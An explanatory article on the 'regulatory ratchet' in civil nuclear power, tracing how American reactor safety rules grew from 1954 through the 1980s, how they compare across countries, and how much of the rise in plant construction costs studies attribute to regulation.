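# The nuclear power regulatory ratchet: how safety rules grew, spread between countries and resisted relaxation

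## What is the nuclear regulatory ratchet?

The nuclear regulatory ratchet is a pattern that many observers see in the history of civil nuclear power, in which governments tighten reactor safety rules more easily than they relax them, so the rules become more demanding overall. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way.

Oddly, the pattern appears in countries with little else in common. France gets most of its electricity from reactors run by a state-owned company. The United States gets about a fifth, mostly from plants that belong to investor-owned utilities. China, a one-party state, is building more reactors than any other country, and Finland has five. Yet a company that wants to run a large new reactor in any of the four must satisfy a national regulator before it starts, provide back-up cooling and put the reactor inside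 a sealed building. It must also keep radiation doses below a legal limit and reduce them further where reasonable, though the American regulator proposed in 2026 to drop the requirement for further reductions.

Safety rules are similar across countries partly because of physics, since a reactor in Normandy can melt down for the same reasons as one in Pennsylvania. But physics does not determine how much to spend on safety, and one would expect countries that disagree about taxes, hospitals and coal to disagree about that too.

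### From industry complaint to theory

The nuclear industry used the term "ratcheting" before political scientists adopted it. In December 1973 the director of regulation at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American reactors, sent the commissioners a paper titled *Regulatory Program for Minimizing and Controlling Ratcheting*. In it, Muntzing (1973) credited the industry with coining the term to describe how safety requirements kept changing while companies designed and built their plants.

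The complaint makes sense only in light of how plants were licensed. A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. The Supreme Court had let the commission permit construction before reaching a final judgement on safety; according to the law article *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, the court cited Congress's wish to give the agency wide latitude with a new technology. Muntzing conceded that, to save time, the staff had often granted construction permits on little more than a conceptual design and a promise to meet certain criteria. Reviewers saw the detailed design much later, after concrete had been poured, and sometimes rejected it, so builders had to tear out finished work and start again. Industry spokesmen said they would accept new requirements if the commission froze them when design work began, a narrower complaint than the word "ratchet" now conveys.

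Muntzing's staff called a new requirement for plants entering review a "forefit", and one for plants that had already passed review a "backfit". "Forefit" fell out of use, but "backfit" is still the term for a new safety requirement that a regulator applies to a plant already licensed or built. The United States has had a formal rule on backfits since 1970, but Tourtellotte (1982), in *Backfitting*, found that officials had rarely invoked it, partly because utilities usually complied without waiting for an order. Under the NRC's later *Backfitting Guidelines*, the staff must show that a backfit would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost, unless the plant needs the change to comply with existing rules or to give the public adequate protection.

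Muntzing saw nothing wrong with ratcheting in itself, because reactor builders had little more than 15 years of experience and requirements were bound to change as they learned more. The commission set up a committee of senior staff to vet new requirements, and Muntzing (1974), in *Regulatory Requirements Review Committee*, also gave it the job of considering "significant relief" from old ones. Between March 1974 and June 1978 the committee made 149 decisions, according to a tally in the files of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975. The committee put 100 of them in category 1, which its chairman, Edson Case, defined as "No backfit", so about two-thirds of the decisions required no changes to existing plants. The tally sorts decisions by which plants they affected, so it doesn't show how many of the 149 relaxed requirements.

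The general theory arrived in the early 1980s. Bardach and Kagan (1981), two political scientists who had interviewed business executives, agency officials and inspectors for their book *Going by the Book*, described a "ratchet effect" across protective regulation of all kinds: agencies find it much easier to add rules than to subtract them. They blamed caution more than zeal. An official who sticks to the existing rules stays out of trouble. Around the same time an electricity trade magazine ran an article under the headline *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned*, on 11 unfinished plants that faced new rules after the accident at Three Mile Island. Only five of the projects were still alive. (The same article noted that the NRC seemed to be joining the government's drive to streamline regulation, so the catch on the wheel was under pressure even then.)

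In *The Regulatory Ratchet*, the law professor Lee (2019) gave a fuller account of the mechanism, arguing that regulators gain little from a good rule and lose little from a bad one. The burden of a rule falls on a large, scattered group of people who seldom notice it, while those who gain from the rule organise to keep it. When the rule causes new problems, the politically easy response is to add another. Lee was writing about American health care, and the argument fits nuclear power only loosely, because utilities are few, organised and very well informed about what regulation costs them. Their customers, who pay much of the bill, are more like Lee's scattered public. Lee also admitted that the model does not explain why the ratchet sometimes fails.

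The economist Robin Hanson put the idea more simply. If disasters lead people to demand stricter rules, and long stretches without disaster never lead them to accept looser ones, then rules can only tighten. *Does Regulation Always Tighten?*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, quoted this argument in order to attack it. The post accepted the logic but argued, mainly using the example of finance, that rules do loosen in practice because industries lobby for weaker rules, administrations relax enforcement, and technology changes until old rules no longer constrain anyone. According to the blog's follow-up, *The Regulation Ratchet, Revisited*, Hanson then claimed only that disasters produce a bias towards tightening, which other biases might offset. This weaker theory is much more believable, but it can't predict which way the rules for a given industry will go without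 evidence about that industry.

### Three claims in one

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 AI Impacts essay on whether regulation could halt artificial intelligence, applies Lee's phrase to reactors in its strongest form. It claims that the NRC tightened its rules until new American plants became uneconomic, and that these rules seem to have held back nuclear research around the world even though they bound only Americans. These are large claims to accept together. For instance, research could stall abroad without foreign governments adopting American rules.

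The ratchet thesis combines three claims: nuclear safety rules tighten, they spread between countries, and they do not loosen. Any of these can be true without the others. Rules might tighten for decades only because engineers kept finding new hazards, yet be easy to relax on request. They might spread without tightening if governments copied lax rules as readily as strict ones. A rulebook might be impossible to shrink even if it had never grown much.

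Rules tighten when they become more stringent, meaning that they demand more safety, regardless of how officials word or enforce them. Page counts are poor evidence of stringency because a longer rulebook may only be a clearer one. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American plants, instead uses the time each operating licence spent under review. That is better evidence, though a review can also take longer because the agency is short of staff or the application is bad. A long period in which requirements stayed level or were relaxed, for example through higher permitted doses or fewer compulsory safety systems, would count against the claim that rules keep tightening.

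Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice makes other governments more likely to choose the same. Similar rules in different countries do not prove diffusion, because two governments can reach the same rule separately if they have the same kind of reactor or are reacting to the same accident. A claim of diffusion needs evidence of how the rule spread, such as an imported design that came with its licensing documents, or an international standard that a ministry copied into national law. It would be evidence against diffusion if countries wrote the same rule without any contact with its supposed source, or if national rules with the same wording required quite different things.

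The claim that rules do not loosen should be the easiest to refute. One clear case of a government weakening an important requirement, and leaving it weakened, would cast doubt on the claim, and several would refute it, but it is hard to decide which changes count. By the mid-1990s American utilities were complaining that the NRC focused on prescriptive detail at the expense of real safety problems, and Congress agreed with them. In 2000 the agency introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which the Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes as its first comprehensive system based on performance and risk. This gave utilities more freedom in how they met standards, which does not count as lowering them.

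The same doubt applies to a rule that the NRC completed in October 2026. The rule lets companies support a licence application with test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that they meet all the agency's requirements (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The wholesale rewrite of the NRC's rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025 will be a harder test. The agency had nearly finished proposing the new rules by early September 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

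### Heat after shutdown, and containment

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, which operators cannot stop. Just after shutdown this heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full output. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, falling to around 15 a day later. Water has to carry the heat away for days and weeks, and if the flow stops for long enough the fuel melts. Much of what reactor rules require, including spare pumps and diesel generators, is there to keep the water moving.

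Containment is a sealed structure around the reactor, usually made of steel and reinforced concrete, meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. It is the barrier that remains if cooling fails. Meserve (2009), in *The global nuclear safety regime*, compares the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the fuel melted, but the containment kept releases within the legal limits. The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, had no containment, and its 1986 accident scattered radioactive material across Europe.

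### Measuring and limiting dose

Most of the world measures radiation dose in sieverts and the United States in rem. Both units adjust for biological harm, and one sievert equals 100 rem. Ordinary doses run to thousandths of these, that is, millisieverts (mSv) and millirem (mrem). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, gives the American figures:

| Dose | mrem | mSv |
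|---|---|---|
| One flight from coast to coast | 3.5 | 0.035 |
| Legal limit for a member of the public, per year, above background | 100 | 1 |
| Average person's dose from all sources, per year | 620 | 6.2 |
| Legal limit for a nuclear worker, per year | 5,000 | 50 |

A dose limit is the maximum radiation dose that a worker or a member of the public may legally receive in a year. These limits are based on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Scientists dispute whether it holds at very low doses.

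A small calculation shows why the assumption matters so much. By the NRC's estimate, which Pappas reports, 100 mrem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 per cent to 20.35 per cent. Over 70 years that person receives 7 rem, so each rem adds about 0.05 percentage points, or 5 deaths for every 10,000 people who receive one rem each. Now suppose that a plant's releases give a million people 1 mrem each. The collective dose is the sum of all their doses:

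1,000,000 people × 0.001 rem = 1,000 person-rem

1,000 person-rem × 0.0005 deaths per person-rem = 0.5 deaths

That is half an expected death in a population where about 200,000 people will die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect it. Under LNT, giving 1,000 people a full rem each would also cause half an expected death, because only the total dose matters. If radiation instead does no harm below some threshold, and 1 mrem is under it, the expected number of deaths is zero.

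Under LNT, there is no natural point above zero at which to stop reducing doses. Regulators set one with ALARA, the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The American ALARA objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 mrem a year, against a public limit of 100. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, and some specialists think that judgement has only ever become stricter. "The 'reasonable' part got lost," the health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas. ALARA is a good place to start looking for a ratchet, because it has governed American practice for 50 years and other countries have adopted it (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*).

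### Who can bind whom

The company that runs a nuclear plant is primarily responsible for its safety, and a national regulator polices the company. In the United States, that regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It can refuse a licence, order changes or shut down a plant, but only within the country.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, writes international safety standards and sends experts to countries that invite them. It cannot inspect a plant's safety without an invitation. Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, pointed out that it cannot even recommend sanctions against a country that performs badly. He thought a world regulator was implausible and perhaps undesirable, because people who live near a plant want a regulator who answers to them and no government will readily give up control of its electricity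 supply.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a body of experts whose advice underlies most national radiation rules, has even less formal power. Governments can choose which of its recommendations to adopt. The United States matches its recommended public limit of 1 mSv a year but has kept a limit of 50 mSv a year for workers, for whom the ICRP recommends an average of no more than 20. European Union directives on radiation and nuclear safety do bind member states. Elsewhere, nobody has the authority to make countries regulate reactors alike, so the similarity between their rules needs another explanation.

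### Seven dates

- 1954: Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act
- 1970: The Atomic Energy Commission adopts the first American backfit rule
- 1975: The NRC opens
- 1979: Accident at Three Mile Island, United States
- 1986: Accident at Chernobyl, Soviet Union
- 2011: Accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Japan
- 2026: The NRC proposes to drop ALARA

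## How did American reactor rules grow from 1954 to the 1980s?

Few people dispute that American reactor rules became much stricter between 1954 and the 1980s. The disagreement is mostly about why. The growth is weak evidence of a ratchet if regulators were catching up with reactors that had outgrown the original rules, but much stronger evidence if they were adding requirements to protect themselves from criticism.

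### The commission's double duty

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from those reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that these duties proved incompatible. The AEC took safety seriously, but it worried more that there would be no industry to regulate. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

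In 1956, a group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder, a much less familiar type of reactor than the water-cooled kind, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The commissioners then added the word "conditional" to the permit and approved it by three votes to one.

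The industry badly wanted the Price-Anderson Act, which provided $500 million of government cover for accident claims. In 1957 a furious Congress used the act to pass three reforms that the commission opposed. It wrote the advisory committee into law, made the committee's reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The hearings gave opponents of nuclear power a place to be heard. By about 1968 they were contesting most applications, according to a contemporary estimate quoted in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022).

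### Bigger reactors, untested cooling

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other customers. The offer did attract them. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count 7 reactor orders in 1965, 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967.

The new reactors were also much larger. Designs grew from about 500 megawatts of electricity to 1,000 within a few years, when nobody had run a reactor much above 200. By the time the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek reactor started up in 1969, the commission had issued construction permits for 38 larger ones. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), an Office of Technology Assessment report for Congress, traced some of the industry's later troubles to this commitment to large reactors before anyone had finished one.

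As reactors grew, their cores gave off more heat after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. Experts had trusted the containment of a small reactor to hold even if the whole core melted. In 1967 a task force led by William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, concluded that they could no longer count on this with large reactors. If a pipe broke and the emergency core cooling system failed to flood the core, molten fuel might get through the containment. Public safety now depended on the cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested.

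In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break. A real core is 12 feet long and the model differed from it in other ways too, so Walker and Wellock call the results "hardly conclusive". But nobody had predicted them, which cast doubt on the calculations behind every licence.

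The commission tried to settle the matter quickly and quietly, and at first did not tell even its congressional oversight committee about the tests. In June 1971 it published interim criteria that in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The news got out, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier, attacked the criteria as vague. Some scientists in the commission's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

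Public hearings began in early 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule changed the interim criteria only slightly, but the commission applied it to reactors that already had licences, which Benson describes as a rare step for a major requirement. The hearings probably harmed the commission more than the reactors, because its own experts disagreed in public about whether the criteria were good enough.

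### Calvert Cliffs and the licensing queue

The courts also enforced environmental requirements. From January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The commission planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental objections only if someone raised them at a hearing. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court rejected the commission's reading of the law, saying it "makes a mockery of the Act".

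The commission now had to prepare its own environmental statement for each plant, covering much more than radiation. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and told industry leaders that October not to expect the agency to fight their battles. Reactor licensing stopped for about 18 months. The ruling affected 88 reactors that were already somewhere between application and licence, according to a 1977 study cited by Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

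It is tempting to blame the ruling for the long licensing delays of the 1970s. Figures from Montgomery and Quirk suggest that it was only part of the cause:

| Year of application | Reactors | Average months to a construction permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 1966 | 16 | 11.9 |
| 1967 | 26 | 13.5 |
| 1968 | 13 | 27.2 |
| 1969 | 11 | 23.5 |
| 1970 | 17 | 38.4 |
| 1971 | 12 | at least 37.5 |
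| 1972 | 6 | 29.3 |

The wait for a permit doubled for applications made in 1968. Overloaded staff are a more likely cause than the ruling, because the typical 1968 applicant had its permit by late 1970, well before the ruling. Between 1965 and 1970 the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The ruling then affected applications from 1970 and 1971, which were already under review. Companies that applied in 1972 knew what the commission would want and waited less, though still more than twice as long as in 1966.

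### A new agency and the growth of guidance

By the early 1970s critics were objecting that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress voted in 1974 to split it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 to regulate the industry but not promote it. President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, partly to speed up licensing.

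The growth in rules began before the split. In November 1970 the old commission began to issue regulatory guides, which describe designs and methods its staff would accept. Benson finds that the number of new guides on plant design and construction peaked at 36 in 1973, while the agency was still promoting nuclear power. The split therefore didn't start the growth, though it did give officials a reason to add rules. An agency with no duty to promote reactors gets little credit when a plant opens and a lot of blame when one melts down, so its officials come to prefer adding rules, like the cautious officials Bardach and Kagan describe.

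The number of guides rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) relies mainly on his 1981 book for this period. Guides are not binding, and some only explained existing requirements, so the increase doesn't mean the rules became seven times stricter.

### A candle and a stuck valve

In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama, was using a candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cable when the flame set fire to the insulation. The fire lasted more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

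The Browns Ferry fire undermined a basic method of reactor regulation. Regulators had dealt with uncertainty by requiring spare equipment, on the assumption that two pumps are unlikely to fail at once. But one fire can disable both pumps if it destroys their cables. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and during the 1970s builders had to guard against it by adding barriers and putting more distance between main and back-up systems.

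The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, exposed a bigger gap in regulators' preparations. For a decade they had prepared mainly for a large pipe to break suddenly, but in this accident a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel didn't show the operators clearly what was wrong. The emergency cooling started as designed, but they turned it down to a trickle. About half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

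The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980 and wrote a long list of new requirements:

- tougher training, testing and licensing for operators, and more use of simulators
- reviews of control rooms and their instruments
- at least two resident NRC inspectors at each site
- studies of how small leaks and faults can grow into serious accidents
- a new NRC office to analyse reports from operating plants
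- an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles of a plant

The evacuation rule gave states a way to obstruct plants they did not want, as the NRC had foreseen. A plan needed the help of state and local authorities, and the NRC could not force them to give it. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Massachusetts did the same for Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire. Most plants had less trouble, and the NRC granted more than 40 full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980.

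### How a late rule disrupts a half-built plant

Many of these requirements arrived while builders were at work. Diablo Canyon, a plant on the California coast, is a good place to see why that was so disruptive, because Komanoff's book includes a detailed account of how its builders had to handle changes. Suppose that crews there have already hung half the pipes when the regulator decides that pipes must withstand a stronger earthquake. (The rule is only an illustration, though the NRC did introduce many like it in the late 1970s.)

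1. Engineers recalculate the forces on each pipe and design stronger supports. Supports that cost a few hundred dollars give way to restraints with shock absorbers that cost many thousands.
2. Crews take out the old supports and fit the new ones, which are bulkier.
3. One new support runs into a cable tray that another crew has already installed. At an ordinary power station the workers would simply shift one or the other. At Diablo Canyon they had to tag the conflict, document it and refer it to an engineer. The engineer then had to draw the change and get it approved before anyone could touch the tray.
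4. This took days or weeks, so the crew packed up, started a different job and came back later to set up again. There were thousands of such changes.
5. Moving the tray may create a new conflict with something else, and the process starts again.

Waiting probably cost more than tearing out and redoing finished work. IFP describes a 1980 study in which workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials or tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. Bad management surely caused some of the waiting. Utilities also made things worse by starting to build before they had finished the design. Because nobody could fix the scope of the job in advance, many contractors had contracts that reimbursed whatever they spent.

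Construction times suggest that the timing of rules mattered as much as their strictness. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* compares plants by the date of their construction permits. For permits issued between 1966 and 1971, the time from permit to commercial operation rose from about 60 months to 80. Plants with permits from 1971 to 1974, which met the most changes in mid-construction, took 120 months on average. Those with permits from 1975 to 1977 averaged about 100, even though the rules had not eased. Their owners could plan for requirements that had surprised the owners of earlier plants. This last group was small, and some of its plants were unfinished when the report came out, so its average was partly a forecast.

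The same report gives figures for what went into a plant:

| Per unit of capacity | Earlier plants | Later plants | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cable, feet per megawatt | 2,000 (1971) | about 5,000 (due 1982–85) | 2.5 times |
| Manual labour, hours per kilowatt | 3.5 (begun 1967) | 21.6 (due 1982–85) | 6.2 times |
| Engineering and field services, hours per kilowatt | 1.3 (1967) | 9.2 (1980) | 7.1 times |

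Concrete and piping increased too. An Oak Ridge study estimated that the quantities of most materials rose by 25 to 50 per cent between the early 1970s and 1980, while an industry association said that materials, equipment and labour had all roughly doubled over the decade. Either way, labour grew much faster than hardware, as one would expect if crews were waiting, redoing work and filling in forms. But under the same federal rules, manual labour ranged from 15 hours per kilowatt at one plant to 33 at another, so the rules alone did not determine how much labour a plant took. It is harder to determine how much of the rise in cost they caused.

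### Which causes mattered most?

The rules grew because of new knowledge, accidents, pressure from courts and intervenors (outsiders with a formal right to take part in a licensing case), and the agency's own incentives. These causes are hard to separate. For example, the core cooling rule began with an experiment, but the commission might have left its interim criteria unchanged without the Union of Concerned Scientists.

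Montgomery and Quirk blame bottlenecks for most of the rise in cost before 1970 and intervenors for most of it afterwards. The claim about intervenors is not fully convincing, because it credits them with stricter safety standards in general as well as environmental and antitrust reviews. Some of those standards would have come anyway, because they responded to accidents such as the Browns Ferry fire.

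In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979), the economist Linda Cohen studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. Yet according to Benson's summary of her results, officials rejected or set aside 89 of intervenors' 103 substantive objections and upheld only four major ones. Even so, applications that drew objections about accidents spent 11.2 months longer in review than others from the same year. Purely procedural objections had no measurable effect.

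Cohen's explanation was that intervenors were asking safety questions the commission could not answer. That seems right to me for the core cooling dispute, where the commission did not know whether the cooling system would work.

 The 11 months may overstate the effect, though, since opponents probably picked fights over plants that already had problems.

The clearest case of an agency tightening a rule for its own sake is the limit on routine releases of radiation. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the commission funded, announced that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received it. The commission replied that this could not happen, and most radiation specialists agreed. Most plants were releasing less than 3 per cent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 per cent in gases. Even so, in June 1971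 the commission proposed design objectives that cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100. Walker and Wellock say it wanted extra protection, but also to reassure the public and undercut its critics. The industry protested, and many critics doubted that the commission would enforce the change. Since most plants were already close to the new level, the change may have cost less than the factor of 100 suggests.

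### Too weak at first, or too strict later?

There is a very strong case that the early rules were too weak. Designers did not consider earthquakes until the early 1960s, when a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault. They had no tornado requirements until a company applied to build in an area prone to tornadoes. The commission licensed large reactors whose containment might not survive a melted core, and relied on cooling systems that it had barely tested. It also paid too little attention to fire and to the people in the control room. Freezing the rules in 1965 would have left all of these mistakes in place.

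The argument that later rules went too far rests more on their paperwork than on the equipment they required. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* reports that structural steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings. Quality-control procedures accounted for virtually all of the difference, and until 1975 nuclear builders could use the ordinary supports. The records have some value because an inspector cannot examine steel once it is encased in concrete, but it is hard to believe that they were worth doubling the price. The Office of Technology Assessment also judged the licensing process "more unpredictable than necessary", though it noted that several utilities had met their budgets and schedules under it.

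Most of the new hardware seems to have been a late correction to rules that had been too lax, and much of the new documentation excessive. There is little record of requirements being removed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements for small leaks and human error to its existing ones for large pipe breaks, and it did not adopt a firmer test for imposing backfits until 1985.

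## How much of the rise in cost did the rules cause?

American utilities that began building reactors in 1974 and 1975 paid nearly four times as much per kilowatt of capacity, adjusted for inflation, as those that began eight years earlier. The evidence suggests that the rules caused perhaps half of this increase, though critics of regulation sometimes blame them for almost all of it. This estimate applies only to American plants of that period.

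The best figures are in the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 study of 75 plants by the US government's energy statisticians. They mainly measured overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it at once and pay no interest. The costs in this table are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt:

| Construction began | Estimated cost at start | Final cost | Estimated months | Months taken |
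|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 | 74 | 112 |

(Eight plants in the last two groups were only about 90 per cent complete, so their "final" figures are late estimates.)

The real cost of a plant, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt to about $3,100. Three-quarters of that increase was in overnight cost, which excludes interest, so most of the extra money went on labour, materials and equipment.

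### What the statistics can separate

Nobody has a direct measure of how much regulation a plant faced. The Energy Information Administration tried a count of regulations and then the size of the nuclear industry, but neither predicted costs better than time alone, because the rules grew almost every year. It used the date construction began instead. With construction time, plant size and other factors held constant, starting a year later added about 9 per cent to overnight cost, which compounds to a doubling over eight years. Actual costs nearly quadrupled, so the starting date accounts for about one of the two doublings.

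Much of the other doubling is associated with slower construction. A plant that took 1 per cent longer to build cost 1.2 per cent more, even excluding interest. The average construction time rose from 91 months to 132, which implies a cost increase of a little over 50 per cent. But a longer schedule does not by itself require more materials. The agency treated construction time as a stand-in for things it could not measure, including new requirements in mid-construction, design changes, bad management and demoralised workers. It admitted that it could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management, and said the importance of this distinction "cannot be overemphasized".

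The 9 per cent also reflects changes other than regulation. What the industry learned over those years should have lowered costs, which hides some of the effect of the rules. Anything else that got worse with time, such as productivity on American building sites, would have raised them.

Coal plants provide a rough comparison, since the same utilities built them with money from the same lenders. According to an article in Multinational Monitor (1986), a Harvard-MIT team under Irvin Bupp found that nuclear costs rose two to three times faster than coal costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Inflation and high wages therefore cannot explain most of the nuclear increase. The comparison probably understates the effect of regulation in general, because coal plants had to fit new pollution controls in the same decade. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) says his 1981 book traced the increases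 for both fuels, using the costs of finished plants as well as their engineering.

### Where the extra money went

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. The engineers who kept the underlying database blamed both the spread of safety rules and the industry's reaction to them, including managers' preoccupation with inspections.

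Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the rise in the containment building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and safety checks slowing down work. People sometimes cite this as the share of the rise in all nuclear costs that regulation caused, but the direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. Even for containment the figure may be too low, because it leaves out safety features that changed the design. For example, Westinghouse's newer reactor has a steel shell five times as thick as the old one, partly so that air can cool it without pumps, and Eash-Gates and colleagues count that change as research and development.

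The productivity figures are more useful. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that a nuclear construction worker installed in an hour fell by 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete by 50 per cent. Productivity fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally, and most steeply just after the Three Mile Island accident. The timing suggests that the new rules were a cause, though crews also lost time to shortages of tools and materials, which had little to do with safety rules.

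The physicist Bernard Cohen used the same database in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990) to compare the median American plant with the best-run ones. In 1987 dollars, labour cost $1,520 per kilowatt at the median plant and $660 at the best, against $520 at a coal plant. Field supervision cost almost five times as much at the median plant as at the best. Cohen attributes the gap to "regulatory turbulence", meaning constant change in the rules. But the best plants had the same regulator and rules, and their labour cost only about a quarter more than a coal plant's, so they either met fewer changes or handled them much better.

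Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide the blame for this gap. They modelled two versions of a 1,144-megawatt plant entering service in 1987:

| | Well-run plant | Median plant |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost, 1987 dollars | 1.456 billion | 2.529 billion |
| Construction time, months | 72 | 98 |

They attributed 40.6 per cent of the extra cost, including interest, to the design and management team, 26.1 per cent to construction subcontractors, 22.2 per cent to the regulator and 11.2 per cent to equipment suppliers. The regulator caused 13 per cent of the extra time.

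These percentages are less precise than they look, and Forsyth and colleagues call their model a stylised exercise. They assumed that the NRC was responsible for all rework due to unfinished designs, because it so often ordered changes in that period. They took their figure for labour productivity from a much later project, and blamed suppliers for any delay that the other causes did not explain. When they assumed less competent subcontractors, the subcontractors' share of the cost rose from 26 to 38 per cent.

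More importantly, the model measures only how much more the median plant cost than a well-run plant under the same rules. If a rule required every plant to buy a second set of pumps, the pumps would add to the cost of both plants, and the regulator's share would not include them. The 22 per cent therefore does not estimate the total cost of regulation.

### What a delay costs

Interest gives delay a price of its own. Suppose that a plant costs $5 billion overnight, that its owner spends the money evenly over the construction period, and that lenders charge 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The total on opening day is the overnight cost multiplied by (e^rT − 1) / rT, where r is the interest rate and T is the number of years:

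5 years: 5 × (e^0.5 − 1) / 0.5 = $6.5 billion

12 years: 5 × (e^1.2 − 1) / 1.2 = $9.7 billion

The seven extra years add $3.2 billion, even though the plant itself is unchanged. At 4 per cent interest, the same delay would add only about $0.9 billion, so delays cost utilities much more if they borrowed when interest rates were high.

The timing of the delay also matters. If the owner finishes the plant in five years but waits another seven for permission to run it, the whole $6.5 billion gathers interest and grows to about $13 billion. Diablo Canyon came close to this. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson, 2022) reports that the plant was effectively finished by 1973 but did not enter commercial operation until 1985, after major work to protect it against earthquakes.

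Most of the delay at Diablo Canyon was regulatory, although it concerned a serious hazard. For an ordinary plant, nobody has a good measurement of the regulator's share. If the 13 per cent from Forsyth and colleagues applied to the imaginary plant, the regulator would be responsible for about $0.4 billion of the $3.2 billion. That is probably too low, since their model assigns unexplained delay to suppliers. Blaming the regulator for the full $3.2 billion would be much less reasonable, because valve shortages and poor management also delayed some plants.

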